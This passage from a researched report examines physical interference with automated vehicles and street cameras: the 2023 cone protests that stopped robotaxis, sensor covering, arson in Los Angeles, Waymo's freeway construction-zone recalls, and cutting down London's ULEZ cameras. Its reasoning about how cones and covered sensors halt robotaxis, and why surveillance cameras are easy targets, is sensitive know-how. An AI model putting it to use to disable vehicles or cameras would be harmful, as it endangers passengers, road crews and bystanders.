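More recent road tests show that sign readers still make many mistakes without tampering. Since 2024, the European Union has required every new car to have intelligent speed assist, which uses a camera, map data or both to show the current speed limit and alert the driver when it changes. To be approved, a system must show the correct limit for at least 90% of the distance in a 250-mile test.

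Thatcham Research, a British car-safety organization, drove three cars for a little over 4,500 miles and published the results in June 2026. Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* gives the scores by distance, as in the official test, and by whether the car showed the correct limit each time the limit changed:

| Car | Correct by distance | Correct at limit changes |
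|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.4% | 90.3% |

The two measures differ because measuring by distance gives a car credit for every mile in which the limit stays the same. The second measure better reflects whether a car can cope with a particular sign, and by that measure even the best of the three cars got about one change in ten wrong. The Tesla was usually wrong by 10 mph, whereas the BMW made fewer but much larger errors.

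Thatcham's engineers blamed the Tesla's errors on poor map data in the countryside and on electronic speed limit signs, and did not mention vandalism. The testers also saw readings of limits that don't exist in Britain, including 100 mph, and warned that a car whose cruise control follows such a reading could brake or accelerate sharply. Six years after McAfee's test, at least some new cars still accepted implausible numbers. Auto Express suggests that the software reject any limit the country doesn't use.

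A wrong map entry, unlike a detector's random mistakes, would probably mislead every car that uses the map at that spot. An attacker might therefore find a place where a certain model shows the wrong limit just by driving around. Auto Express does not report whether the errors recurred on a second pass.

Much of the growing research on damaged and partly hidden signs is done on computers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tests whether vision-language models can identify the meaning of 30 British road signs as less of each sign is visible. A computer covers each sign with a rectangle that grows from the lower edge, as if a vehicle in front were blocking the view. The test images range from the whole sign to 10% of it, in seven steps. *Training A Neural Network For Partially Occluded Road Sign Identification* (2025) tests whether a network trained only on fully visible signs can recognize partly covered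 ones, and whether training on artificial coverings helps with real ones.

Real examples of damage are harder to find. *A VLM-Enhanced Framework for Comprehensive Traffic Sign Condition Assessment* (2026) describes a model that grades signs for maintenance, with categories for graffiti, fading, bent metal and foliage. The researchers collected only 89 of the project's 706 pictures of damaged signs by hand, in Columbia, Missouri. Another 317 came from a public dataset, and the researchers made the remaining 300 by adding artificial damage to pictures. *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists glare, bad weather, motion blur and low resolution as persistent challenges.

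Partial covering is also only one kind of damage. A leaf or a patch of mud hides part of a sign, so the car will probably fail to read it or have to guess. McAfee's tape added a stroke and left the rest of the sign visible. A model could do well on half-hidden signs and still read a taped 3 as an 8, so good scores in covering tests are weak evidence of how well it reads signs with graffiti.

Nobody appears to have publicly traced a crash of a robotaxi or an assisted car to a defaced, covered or stolen sign. The Florida crash killed people in a car with no such technology, and McAfee's test hurt no one. The lack of a known case is only partly reassuring, because if an assisted car displayed the wrong speed limit and its driver crashed while speeding, investigators might blame the driver and never check what the camera had read.

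## From thrown rocks to traffic cones (2017 to 2023)

The Welsh vandals were angry about a speed limit, and any effect on cars that misread the signs was incidental. Around Chandler, Arizona, a suburb of Phoenix where Waymo tested its vans, people attacked the vehicles themselves. In the years up to 2018 they threw rocks at the vans, slashed tyres and threatened the employees who usually sat at the wheel. These attacks could have hurt someone, but they would have worked just as well on an ordinary van because they didn't exploit how Waymo's vans saw the street.

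In 2017 the artist James Bridle made an artwork about a weakness that only a driverless car would have. Bridle ringed a car with road markings, a broken line on the outside and a solid one on the inside. A driver may normally cross such a pair from the broken side but not from the solid side, so a car that obeyed markings without exception could enter the ring but never leave. The artwork doesn't show that any company's car would have stayed put, but the idea behind it turned out to matter. If a machine follows a rule without exception, anyone who can trigger the rule can hold the machine in place.

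### A game at the crosswalk

In 2018 Adam Millard-Ball, who studies transport and cities, used game theory to examine the rule that a driverless car always gives way to a person in its path. When a pedestrian and a car reach a crosswalk at the same moment, each would rather go first, but a collision is far worse for both than waiting. Game theorists call this a game of chicken.

The payoffs below are invented for illustration. Going first is worth 1, waiting is worth 0, and a collision is worth −100 to each side. Each cell lists the pedestrian's payoff, then the car's.

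| | Car gives way | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out | 1, 0 | −100, −100 |
| Pedestrian waits | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

With a human driver, the pedestrian can't be certain which column applies. If the driver gives way with probability $p$, stepping out is better than waiting only when

$$p\cdot 1-(1-p)\cdot 100>0,\quad\text{that is, when } p>\tfrac{100}{101}\approx 0.99.$$

A pedestrian who thinks that one driver in fifty is looking at a phone should therefore stay on the kerb.

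A robotaxi that always gives way raises $p$ to 1, so stepping out earns the pedestrian 1 every time. The car can't deter this, because its only alternative to stopping is a collision. In Millard-Ball's model, pedestrians could therefore walk out in front of such cars with impunity. Streets might become better for walking, but the cars would lose time in busy neighbourhoods, which could put people off using them.

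At least with these numbers, a small doubt is enough to change the result. A pedestrian who is 98% sure that the car will stop does better to wait, even if the car would have stopped. In Vice's *‘Week of Cone’*, a member of Safe Street Rebel, a San Francisco group that campaigns against cars, complained that robotaxis used to come to a complete stop when they detected a pedestrian at a crosswalk, but now they would "kind of inch into the crosswalk". In the game, inching forward would give a car back some of its bargaining power. But this is one activist's impression, and the companies may have had other reasons for the change, if there was one.

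The game also assumes that the person in the road wants to get to the other side. In 2020, Moore and colleagues studied people who obstruct automated cars for sport. These people want the car to stop, so they have no reason to move on after a few seconds. The main drawback for them is having to stay there, because the car may drive off once the road is clear. A traffic cone removes that drawback because it stays on the car after the person has gone.

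### The cone campaign in San Francisco

Safe Street Rebel formed during the pandemic to keep roads such as the city's Great Highway free of cars. By 2023 it was campaigning for fewer cars and more public transport, and it saw robotaxis as another way for the car industry to entrench itself. Members didn't think better software would solve the problem. "Whoever or whatever is driving," one of them told Vice, "a car is still a car." They also objected that companies were experimenting on residents without their consent.

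The group says it found its method by accident. A few members out walking one night noticed a disabled driverless car with a cone on its hood. They couldn't tell whether the cone had stopped the car or somebody had put it there to mark a car that had already stopped. They tried it and found that placing a cone on the hood was enough to stop a car.

In early July 2023 the group announced a "Week of Cone" on social media. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, was due to vote on July 13 on whether to let Waymo and Cruise charge fares throughout San Francisco. One of the group's posts drew about 4.6 million views, and about 35 news outlets asked for interviews.

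A reporter from Mission Local (2023), a San Francisco news site, followed four members on the night of July 8. They set out by bicycle at about 9:30 pm with cones in their baskets. They stopped a Waymo and a Cruise car on Steiner Street and a second Cruise car at Fell and Baker streets at 10:40 pm, then went home at 11. An older man watching told them to keep up the good work. Some cones had the utility PG&E's name on them. Members said they picked up abandoned cones and never took one that was marking a hazard, though a passer-by can't always tell what a cone is there for.

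The group tried to choose empty cars and to avoid bus stops and cars in the middle of an intersection, because it wanted to provoke people without disrupting the city too much. At least once that night, the activists tried to put a cone on a Waymo with dark windows, and a passenger inside swore at them. Afterwards they agreed to call out "clear" once they were sure a car was empty.

KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* (2023) describes a car immobilized by a cone. Its side lights began to flash orange, and it would not move until somebody came to remove the cone. According to the activists, a company team could arrive within ten minutes. Unlike a slashed tyre, the cone had no reported lasting effect.

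Counts of the stopped cars come mostly from the group itself. Members told Mission Local that they had stopped about ten vehicles on their best night that week. They also said they sometimes stopped the same Cruise car more than once, which they could tell because Cruise gave each car a name. KQED attributes dozens of incidents to the group over a few months.

Cruise said that the cones had no significant effect on its service, and rough arithmetic supports that. Cruise was running about 300 cars in the city at night, and Waymo about 100. If a 90-minute outing stopped ten cars for ten minutes each, the two fleets together lost about 0.3% of their time on the road. If each rescue took half an hour, the loss would still have been below 1%. The cones mattered much more as publicity. One organizer said the group liked the image of a car with billions of dollars of investment behind it "being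 disabled by a common traffic cone". Members also plainly enjoyed themselves, which made the protest hard to distinguish from obstruction for sport.

Waymo took it more seriously. Stumpf (2023), in *Grumpy Locals Are Sabotaging Cruise and Waymo Robotaxis With Traffic Cones*, quotes a statement in which the company called the group's understanding of how the cars operate "incorrect", described the stunt as vandalism, and said it would report interference to the police. Vice asked how a cone could count as vandalism when California's definition requires someone to deface, damage or destroy property, but received no reply before publication. San Francisco's police did not say whether it was a crime when Mission Local asked. The activists weren't sure either, so they insisted on anonymity.

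In August, the commission voted 3 to 1 to let both companies carry paying passengers at all hours. If the campaign was meant to change that vote, it failed. People used cones again in later incidents in Denver, and people in Santa Monica blockaded robotaxis.

### Cars that stalled without a cone

City officials had opposed the expansion for separate reasons. The police and fire departments counted 55 times in six months when driverless cars got in the way of rescue work, according to KQED. Cars drove through yellow emergency tape, ran over fire hoses, blocked fire station driveways and failed to move out of crews' way.

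Taylor (2023) reports in *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* that the fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, said her department had logged 66 incidents since May 2022 and that they were becoming more frequent. The two totals cover different periods and perhaps different agencies, so they don't contradict each other. Robotaxis were also involved in 12 reported incidents on the city's transit network between September 2022 and March 2023. In one, a car blocked a bus in a narrow street, and in another, a car stopped just in front of a light-rail train.

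These figures make the cones look less exceptional. Over a few months, activists stopped dozens of cars, and over roughly the same time the cars obstructed emergency crews dozens of times without any interference. The unprovoked stalls could also be worse. In 2022 a group of Cruise cars got stuck and blocked traffic for hours until employees came to drive them away. The activists, by contrast, chose their spots with some care and expected a rescue team within minutes.

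The comparison is rough because a car that drives over a hose hasn't stalled, and because nobody independently counted the conings. Still, an organizer had a point when they told KQED that the group didn't really need cones to show how vulnerable the cars were.

It also left the group in an awkward position, because a car with a cone on its hood can block buses and emergency vehicles, which was one of the group's complaints about robotaxis. The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency, which runs the city's buses and had itself complained about stalled robotaxis, said it did not endorse anything that might cause more stalls.

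### Why a cone on the hood stops the car

Reporters watched the cars stop, and neither company denied that they did, but the reason is much less certain. KQED asked both Waymo and Cruise and got no answer. Waymo said the group had misunderstood the technology but didn't identify the mistake or offer a correct explanation. Every published account of the mechanism is therefore a guess by someone outside the companies.

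Mission Local states that the cars take cones as sure signs of an emergency, but gives no source. The claim can't be quite right, because cones are common on city streets and a car that treated each one as an emergency would make little progress.

The activists suspected that the cone partly blocked the lidar on the roof. This is possible, and a car that can't see well enough should stop. But Waymo's sensors overlap, and a cone on the hood would leave much of the view from the roof clear. The explanation works only if losing part of the view is enough to force a stop, and the companies hadn't published a threshold for that.

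Ziwen Wan, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, gave a more general explanation. He had found that ordinary objects near the road could make driving software halt abruptly, swerve or stop in the middle of the road, partly because engineers make the software as conservative as possible. His research used open-source data, so it shows that this kind of failure exists but not that it explains what happened to Waymo's and Cruise's cars.

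A simpler possibility is that the cone, like a person at the bumper, is too close for the software to find a clear path. The car can back away from an ordinary obstacle or steer round it, but a cone on the hood moves with the car. This would explain why the car waits for a person to remove the cone. But this explanation is inferred from Waymo's general descriptions of its software, and the sensors might well ignore an object that close.

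Replacing the cone with a plain box of the same size would help distinguish between these explanations. The box should stop the car just as well if proximity matters, but not if the cone's meaning does. The companies could run this test on a track in an afternoon, and may have done so, but they have not published a result.

### Robotaxis that drove past the cones

Waymo had the opposite problem in the spring of 2026. Its cars had begun carrying passengers on freeways the year before, and some of them drove into lanes that road crews had closed.

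Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), lists six events in Phoenix, one on April 11 and five on April 19. In these events, cars failed to recognize ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had given the cars better information about closures. Then, on May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered freeway lanes with active construction by driving between the cones that marked the closure.

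This was much more frightening for passengers than a stall. Elliot Slade and his fiancée were riding through San Francisco in May when their Waymo entered a construction zone. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, Slade recalls construction signs, lights and police in the distance, and says the car sped up. He thought they were going to die. Police chased the car, which eventually left the freeway for a residential neighbourhood.

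Waymo stopped freeway service again and in June recalled 3,871 vehicles to update their software. It told NHTSA that a car might enter a construction zone at speed because the software failed to recognize the zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The update was supposed to improve recognition, correct the priorities and make the car slow down when it detected a possible construction zone. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned roadworks and gave remote assistance more ability to help a car that had entered a construction zone. Freeway rides began to return on June 25, and by June 29 every car that could drive itself had the new software.

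The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. The last three apparently involved the cars that entered a closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. A day later, another Waymo tried to overtake police who were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and drove briefly onto the shoulder before officers blocked it.

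California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars, responded on November 11 by barring Waymo's from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) quotes the department's finding that the cars posed an "imminent hazard" because they kept entering zones where people were working. The department pointed out that the new incidents came after the restrictions and corrections that followed the incidents in May. It will lift the ban only when Waymo shows it has fixed the problem.

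Waymo suspended freeway service in other states too, though its cars kept driving on ordinary streets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). On November 19 the company filed a second recall over closed freeway lanes, covering 4,488 vehicles. It was still working on a remedy at the end of the month. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn incidents.

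The June filing describes 13 cases, and Waymo counted 11 more in the autumn, so the update left much of the problem unsolved. It is unclear whether the update helped, because the totals don't include how many miles the cars drove on freeways or how many closures they passed correctly.

### Two ways to interpret a cone

The same way of seeing can lead a car to stop for one cone and drive between several others, although the two behaviors look inconsistent. A cone is a physical object that a car shouldn't hit, but it is also part of a message that depends on where the other cones are. A line of cones closes a lane even when there is plenty of room to drive between them.

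Software that handled cones only as objects would keep the car stopped with a cone against the windscreen, but would drive through a gap in a closure because it could do so without hitting anything. Waymo's software is meant to treat a row of cones as a closed lane, but recognizing the row is harder than detecting each cone. At freeway speed, the car has to infer a boundary from separate objects, some of them far away or hidden behind traffic.

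The software may instead have recognized the closure on May 18 but ranked another hazard above it. In that case, it identified the cones well enough, and the error was in how the car responded. The filing doesn't separate the two causes or assign either to a particular car. Speed probably affects the ranking. Stopping when in doubt makes sense on a city street, but on a freeway a stopped car is a hazard to the traffic behind it, so the cautious choice is less obvious.

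The Phoenix cases involved signs instead of cones, and they are relevant to how well a stored map protects a car. A ramp may be closed for only one night, so the car has to detect the closure with its sensors or rely on staff to enter it in advance. Six times in April, neither method kept the car out. Nobody had tampered with anything, but the cars still missed something real, which is the goal of a hiding attack.

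November's other recall also involved temporary signals, in this case from police officers directing traffic by hand. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* describes a collision in which a Waymo followed an officer's directions until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. A human driver told to wait would normally keep waiting if a truck passed in front of the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software for this fault by November 6.

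Comparing the hood cones with the freeway cones has limits. Three years of software development separate them, only the first set involved Cruise's cars, and no one has confirmed why the cars in that set stopped. A 2026 Waymo may not react to a cone on its hood exactly as a 2023 one did.

The two errors also give a troublemaker very different opportunities. In 2023 anyone with a cone could choose a car and stop it within seconds. No one has reported using cones to send a robotaxi into a closed lane, and the cars that entered one did so without interference. The closed-lane error resembles Gilmer and colleagues' test set attack, in which the attacker just waits for an error.

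The freeway incidents suggest that ordinary mistakes aren't random, contrary to one objection to that attack. Five of the six Phoenix events happened on a single day, all seven of the May cases in the Bay Area happened on another, and three cars entered the same closure near Burlingame. Every car in a fleet runs much the same software, so a closure that confuses one is likely to confuse the next. When a human driver misreads a row of cones, that is little evidence that the driver behind will do the same. Robotaxis can keep entering a closure they misread until the company notices and keeps the rest away.

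## Burned cars and covered or broken sensors (2024 to 2026)

A company can also keep its robotaxis away from a place where people are destroying them, as Waymo did in Los Angeles in June 2025 after protesters burned at least five of its cars. Attacks in 2024 were smaller. In February, people in San Francisco attacked two Waymos a week apart, and only the first attack was related to how the cars see.

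On the night of February 3, Robert Moreno and his husband were a couple of minutes into a Waymo ride in pouring rain when somebody tried to cover the car's sensors just as the traffic light turned green (Pena, 2024, *SF couple describes feeling 'trapped' riding in Waymo driverless car*). Moreno tapped the support button, and Waymo's staff spoke to the couple. The person walked away some minutes later. Pena mentions no injuries, damage or charges. Waymo later told the couple that riders should stay inside during an attack until one of its team arrives, unless they urgently need to get out.

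Griffith, a New York Times reporter who seems to be describing the same incident, writes that covering the sensors effectively disabled the car, though the attacker's presence may have been enough to keep it stopped.

The second attack destroyed a Waymo during Lunar New Year celebrations in Chinatown on February 10. A crowd surrounded the car, broke its windows and set off fireworks inside, according to *Videos show San Francisco crowd destroying Waymo robotaxi* (Mollman, 2024). Onlookers cheered. The car had no passengers, and Popular Science's *A crowd torched a Waymo robotaxi in San Francisco* reports no injuries.

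Investigators ruled the fire arson and identified a 14-year-old boy as the suspect. Detectives searched his home in late March and said they found evidence linking him to the fire. Local News Matters' *San Francisco police identify teen suspected in Waymo autonomous vehicle arson case* (2024) reports that prosecutors filed charges and that the juvenile probation department would decide whether to arrest him.

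Fireworks would have burned an ordinary car just as well, but the robotaxi was more vulnerable because nobody was inside to drive it away as the crowd gathered, and its software would not drive through people.

### The Los Angeles fires

On Sunday, June 8, 2025, protests against federal immigration raids turned violent in downtown Los Angeles. CBS News' *Waymo suspends car service in downtown Los Angeles* (2025) describes the charred remains of five Waymos spread across a street. Waymo counted at least six damaged cars, including the burned ones, according to *At least 6 Waymo autonomous vehicles have been vandalized amid anti-ICE protests* (Mathews, 2025). Passengers had got out before the attacks, and Waymo reported no injuries to riders or staff.

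Little remained of the burned cars. Scientific American's *Thermal Runaway Explains Why Waymo Cars Burned So Completely* (2025) attributes this to their lithium-ion batteries. In thermal runaway, heat from one failing cell sets off the next. The temperature passed 1,000°C, and the batteries gave off hydrogen fluoride, a toxic gas. The police warned people to stay out of the area. A burning robotaxi, like any burning electric car, can therefore endanger people who were never near its path.

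Waymo declined to estimate the damage. Analysts quoted by Mathews put the cost of one of its Jaguars at $150,000 to $200,000, so replacing five would cost $750,000 to $1 million. The per-car estimate also gives a rough idea of what the Chinatown fire cost.

The protesters probably didn't set out to attack the robotaxis. They also set fire to rental scooters and several police cars, and Waymo said it believed its vehicles had simply been in the area. Later that week, CBS News' *Waymo expands car service suspension ahead of weekend protests in LA* (2025) reported that the federal Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives had joined the search for the people responsible.

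### Taking a district out of service

On Monday, Waymo stopped serving downtown Los Angeles and removed its cars with guidance from the police, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Halts LA Service After Cars Destroyed During Protests* (2025). It also blocked its cars from entering the district but continued rides elsewhere in the city, according to 404 Media's *Waymo Pauses Service in Downtown LA Neighborhood* (2025).

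A robotaxi company can keep its cars out of an area more thoroughly than an ordinary taxi firm, which has to persuade each driver to stay away. Waymo says in its 2020 safety report that riders can't choose a destination outside the service area and that the software won't plan a route beyond it, so redrawing the boundary should keep out every car at once.

San Francisco had only one isolated case of vandalism during its protests, but SiliconANGLE's *After cars destroyed in protests, Waymo suspends operations in parts of LA* (2025) reports that Waymo soon suspended service in part of that city too. Gazetteer SF's *The robotaxis are scared* reports that Waymo and Zoox, a rival still testing its cars, avoided protest areas there for a second day.

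By the end of the week, Waymo had paused service throughout Los Angeles, and as far as Santa Monica, Inglewood and Glendale, as a precaution before the "No Kings" protests planned for Saturday, June 14. It did so even though the organizers had told people to remain peaceful and leave weapons at home. KFI AM 640's *After Cars Torched, Waymo Robotaxis Suspended During "No Kings" Protests* (2025) reports that the company planned to extend the pause on Saturday to San Francisco, Austin, Atlanta and Phoenix.

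Waymo probably resumed service in downtown Los Angeles soon afterwards. By June 18 it had announced a larger service area of more than 120 square miles, according to KFI AM 640's *Waymo to Expand Autonomous Service Across More of LA* (2025). That report gives no date for a return to downtown, but California Insider's *Waymo Expands Driverless Car Services in California* lists downtown among the areas in the announcement.

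#### Comparing the two losses

Waymo has not published how many rides it lost, but its other figures allow a rough estimate for the five burned cars. In 2026 its 3,000 cars were giving 400,000 rides a week, or about 19 per car per day. At that rate, the five cars would have given about 95 rides a day. Waymo's whole fleet averaged about 41,000 rides a day in 2025, based on the yearly total of 15 million that Griffith reports.

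A downtown closure therefore prevents more rides than the fires did if the district normally has over 95 a day, which seems likely for the centre of Los Angeles. Suspending service in every city for a full day would prevent as many rides as losing those five cars for 14 months. That is an upper limit for June 14, since the pause may not have covered every district or the whole day.

The losses are closer when measured in money. At an assumed fare of $20, 41,000 rides bring in about $820,000, roughly the price of five cars. Most of the riders could presumably also find another way to travel. But the comparison shows that a fire can affect service well beyond the burned car. The activists with cones in 2023 had to reach every car they stopped, and the two fleets lost well under 1% of their time on the road as a result. In June 2025 the fires led Waymo to withdraw untouched cars in cities where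 nobody had burned any.

The company chose to withdraw the cars, with good reason, because a car stuck in a crowd puts its riders at risk. But if it always responds this way, a group that wants robotaxis out of a district might only need to burn a few, or make the company expect an attack. Computing a pattern to fool the cars' cameras wouldn't help the group do this.

### Sensors broken by hand

Later that summer, prosecutors charged a 45-year-old man over four incidents involving Waymos, according to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Man Charged in Connection with Multiple Vandalism Incidents of Waymo Vehicles* (2025). They allege that on July 4 he dived onto a car's hood and put a traffic cone on its sensor dome. On July 29 he allegedly damaged one car's tyres and mirror and, less than half an hour later, another's top sensor and windscreen wiper. On August 11 he allegedly stamped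 on a car's windscreen until it caved in, with a passenger inside the car. The announcement does not mention any injuries.

He faced three counts of vandalism causing more than $400 of damage and one count involving less than $400 by someone with earlier vandalism convictions. Since there were four incidents and four counts, prosecutors apparently treated the cone on the sensors as vandalism. The charges don't fully answer the question Vice asked Waymo in 2023 about how a cone could count as vandalism if it broke nothing, because diving onto the hood could have caused damage by itself and a charge isn't a conviction.

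In July 2026, a man climbed onto a Waymo at Sunset Boulevard and Edgemont Street in East Hollywood at about 1:35 pm and pulled pieces off the lidar on its roof. The windscreen was shattered, and a bystander's video shows other cars driving around the stopped robotaxi, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Shirtless man arrested after police say he climbed, vandalized a Waymo*. Police arrested the man on suspicion of vandalism.

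The Los Angeles Times dates the attack to Sunday, July 12, while *LAPD Arrests Alleged Vandal of Hollywood Waymo* (2026) says it happened on Saturday and cites the police. La Opinión's *Hombre vandaliza taxi autónomo de Waymo en Los Ángeles* (2026) also says Saturday, and reports that the man shouted at the car's sensors and at other drivers. It was unclear whether anyone was inside the car. None of the three reports mentions an injury, a repair bill or a suspension of service.

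This is poor evidence of what losing a lidar does to a robotaxi, since the car might have stopped for the man even with the lidar intact. Waymo could probably tell from the car's records whether it had stopped before the first piece came off.

### What the car does when something covers a sensor

The car first has to detect the blockage. Waymo says in its safety report that the system runs thousands of fault checks every second, but doesn't explain how the system recognizes a covered sensor. Two of the company's patent documents describe possible methods, but the cars may not use them.

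*Methods and Systems for Detecting Obstructions on a Sensor Housing* (Braley, Hu and colleagues, 2022) proposes comparing repeated scans from a lidar inside its protective housing. This could work because the street moves through the lidar's view as the car drives, while mud on the housing stays in the same part of every scan.

*Detecting sensor occlusion with compressed image data* (Evans, 2022) describes a way to detect a blocked camera from its compressed images. Compression shrinks a plain picture, such as the inside of a bag, much more than a detailed one, such as a busy street, so an unusually small file suggests that something is covering the lens. A car that stores or sends its images has to compress them anyway, so the test would need little extra computing.

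Another approach is to train a neural network to recognize blocked camera images. On the developer blog of the chipmaker Nvidia, Bajpayee describes ClearSightNet, a network that marks which parts of an image are fully blocked and which are only unclear. It also calculates the share of the image affected. A carmaker could use that figure to decide when the car should refuse to start automated driving, ask the owner to clean the lens, or give the camera less weight when it disagrees with other sensors.

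These methods detect missing information, so they would be unlikely to help against an adversarial patch. A camera pointed at a stickered stop sign still takes a sharp picture, and the error comes later, when the detector misinterprets it. If a patch did work on a robotaxi, it might therefore cause no alarm, whereas the car has a good chance of noticing a hand over the lens.

Once the car detects a blockage, it can try to clean the sensor. Waymo (2021) lists water-repellent films, bodywork that directs air past the sensors, puffs of air and wipers on its fifth-generation equipment. Waymo's *Creating an All-Weather Driver* (2025) also mentions heating for winter weather. The company designed these systems for rain, dust and ice, and they would presumably do little against a cone or someone's hand.

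If cleaning fails, the car has to rely on its other sensors. Scott Moura, an engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, told Pena that blocking the sensors was like blindfolding a driver, but this is accurate only if nearly all of them are covered, which is hard to do by hand because their views overlap. Covering one sensor may still matter more than it used to. Waymo (2026) explains that its new 17-megapixel cameras let the car see all around with fewer of them, so each one probably accounts for a larger share of the view.

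The last step is deciding whether to keep driving. According to the safety report, the car may pull over or simply stop, depending on the type of road, the traffic and how serious the failure is. A sudden snowstorm, for example, can make it stop until conditions improve. Waymo does not disclose how many sensors the car can lose before it stops, which ones matter most, or whether the car treats a deliberate covering differently from dirt. It is also unclear from outside what the car does while it waits for remote assistance; Smith, the legal scholar who criticized Waymo's behaviour in the San Francisco power failure, wrote that he did not know.

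Some secrecy is reasonable, since people could learn from a published threshold how much they need to cover. But secrecy also keeps outside researchers and riders from judging how safely the car responds when its sensors are covered.

### Covering a sensor on a moving car

The sensor covering in February 2024 involved a car waiting at a red light. A waiting car is already in the safest state its software could choose, so the worst likely result is that it stays put when the light changes, trapping its riders and blocking the traffic behind it.

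Losing a sensor at speed is more dangerous because the car has to keep driving until it can stop. At 30 mph it covers about 13 metres a second. Braking gently, at 3 metres per second squared, it would need about 4.5 seconds and 30 metres to stop. Over that distance it depends on the sensors that still work, the stored map, and what it had already detected. An inertial unit, which measures the car's own motion, can still track its position and heading when another sensor fails. This helps the car stay in its lane, but the unit can't detect a child stepping off the kerb.

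The danger in those seconds depends on how much of its view the car has lost. With one camera covered, lidar and radar should still detect a person ahead, and the car may not need to stop. If the car loses every forward view at once, it travels blind for some distance even if it brakes promptly, and it may stop in a live lane. Mud thrown up by a truck could cause a milder version of the same problem, so engineers have to prepare for it even without attackers.

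A person on foot would find it hard to do this deliberately, because covering a sensor by hand requires getting close to the car, and a robotaxi will normally slow down or stop when it detects somebody that close. The same behavior that makes robotaxis easy to stall therefore gives some protection against the more dangerous attack. The protection is incomplete, since people do go after cars in traffic. Mathews recalls a man with a hatchet who chased several Cruise taxis around San Francisco, sometimes with passengers inside, though she does not say that he targeted the sensors.

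In none of the attacks described here is it confirmed that somebody covered a sensor while a robotaxi was moving, though this may have happened without much publicity. The closest case is from July 4, 2025, when the man in San Francisco allegedly put a cone on a car's sensor dome. The District Attorney says he dove onto the hood first, but does not say whether the car was still moving when he did.

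## Covered and damaged street cameras (2023 to 2026)

A camera on a pole is an easier target than a sensor on a robotaxi, because it can't drive away and has no passengers to call for help. People have covered, cut down and stolen these cameras in far greater numbers. Most of the targets were plate readers, which photograph passing vehicles and use software to turn each number plate into text. Britain developed the technology in the mid-1970s for terrorism investigations, according to Pew Research Center's *What We Know* (2026). Covering or cutting down a plate reader stops it recording but doesn't disrupt traffic.

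### London's emission-zone cameras

London charges drivers of more polluting vehicles to use its Ultra Low Emission Zone (ULEZ) and identifies the vehicles with cameras that read number plates. The mayor, Sadiq Khan, extended the zone to the whole city on August 29, 2023. Transport for London was installing 2,750 cameras in the new areas, according to City A.M.'s *ULEZ camera vandalism ‘will not stop’ London expansion*. Opponents had been attacking the cameras for months before the expansion. Online videos showed people nicknamed "Blade Runners" cutting the wires or removing whole cameras.

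By August 15 the police had recorded 288 incidents. Motor Transport's *Police probe spate of attacks on London ULEZ cameras* (2023) lists about 185 reports of damaged cables, 164 of stolen cameras and 38 of obscured ones. These total 387, so some incidents must be counted under more than one heading, presumably because a thief usually has to cut the cable first. Covering, the least damaging method, made up only about a tenth of the reports. The real share may be higher, since a bag that blows off before TfL notices it won't be counted.

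The attacks increased once the larger zone opened. From April to October, police counted 767 reports of damaged cameras and 220 of stolen ones, according to BBC News' *Ulez*. Reports peaked at 285 in September and fell to 192 in October. The total of 987 is roughly one report for every three new cameras. The share of cameras put out of action was probably lower, because vandals may have attacked some repeatedly and the count may include cameras in the older zone. RAC's *Met Police reveal nearly 1,000 ULEZ cameras have been stolen or damaged* treats the 987 reports as 987 separate cameras, but the police figures don't show this.

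The counts are also incomplete. When the Metropolitan Police released figures in 2024 under a freedom of information request, it said they covered only damage reported by TfL and excluded direct reports from officers or the public.

#### Repairs and sentences

Court cases give some idea of the repair costs. Peter Whibley did £1,800 of damage to a camera pole in Tolworth, and he and two other men who attacked a camera in Bromley avoided jail, according to Highways News' *ULEZ vandals avoid jail for camera attacks*. UKPOL's *Stephen Harwood-Stamper Found Guilty of Damaging Ulez Camera* reports that Harwood-Stamper, a former engineer, cut down a camera hours after it went up and had to pay TfL £2,467 and do 80 hours of unpaid work. If each of the 987 reported incidents had cost between £1,800 and £2,467, the bill for those seven months would have been about £1.8 million to £2.4 million, which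 is probably too high because a cut cable should be cheaper to fix than a pole.

Repair crews faced threats as well as extra work. Joseph Nicholls urged members of a Facebook group to damage cameras, then emailed the company that runs them, threatening to hit any of its electricians he saw. BBC News' *Man sentenced for encouraging Ulez camera vandalism* reports that the sentencing judge said he had contributed to a movement that led to 174 vandalized cameras.

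The 987 reports had led to only five arrests and two charges by the time the police published them. According to the Metropolitan Police's *Eight arrests for conspiracy to destroy ULEZ cameras*, officers arrested eight more people in July 2025 on suspicion of conspiring to destroy cameras, and one of them had allegedly threatened and harassed a repair team.

The longest sentence went to Kevin Rees, who blew up a camera in south-east London with a home-made bomb on December 6, 2023. In October 2026 a judge found a terrorist connection and jailed him for 15 years. The Metropolitan Police's *Man jailed for 15 years over ULEZ camera explosion* (2026) describes shrapnel that went through a passing car into the bottom of a passenger seat, and a piece of metal that flew more than 100 metres and damaged the window frame of a child's bedroom. Nobody was hurt. Somebody else had already cut the camera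 down that day, so the bomb endangered many people and did almost nothing more to disable the camera.

### Plate readers in American cities

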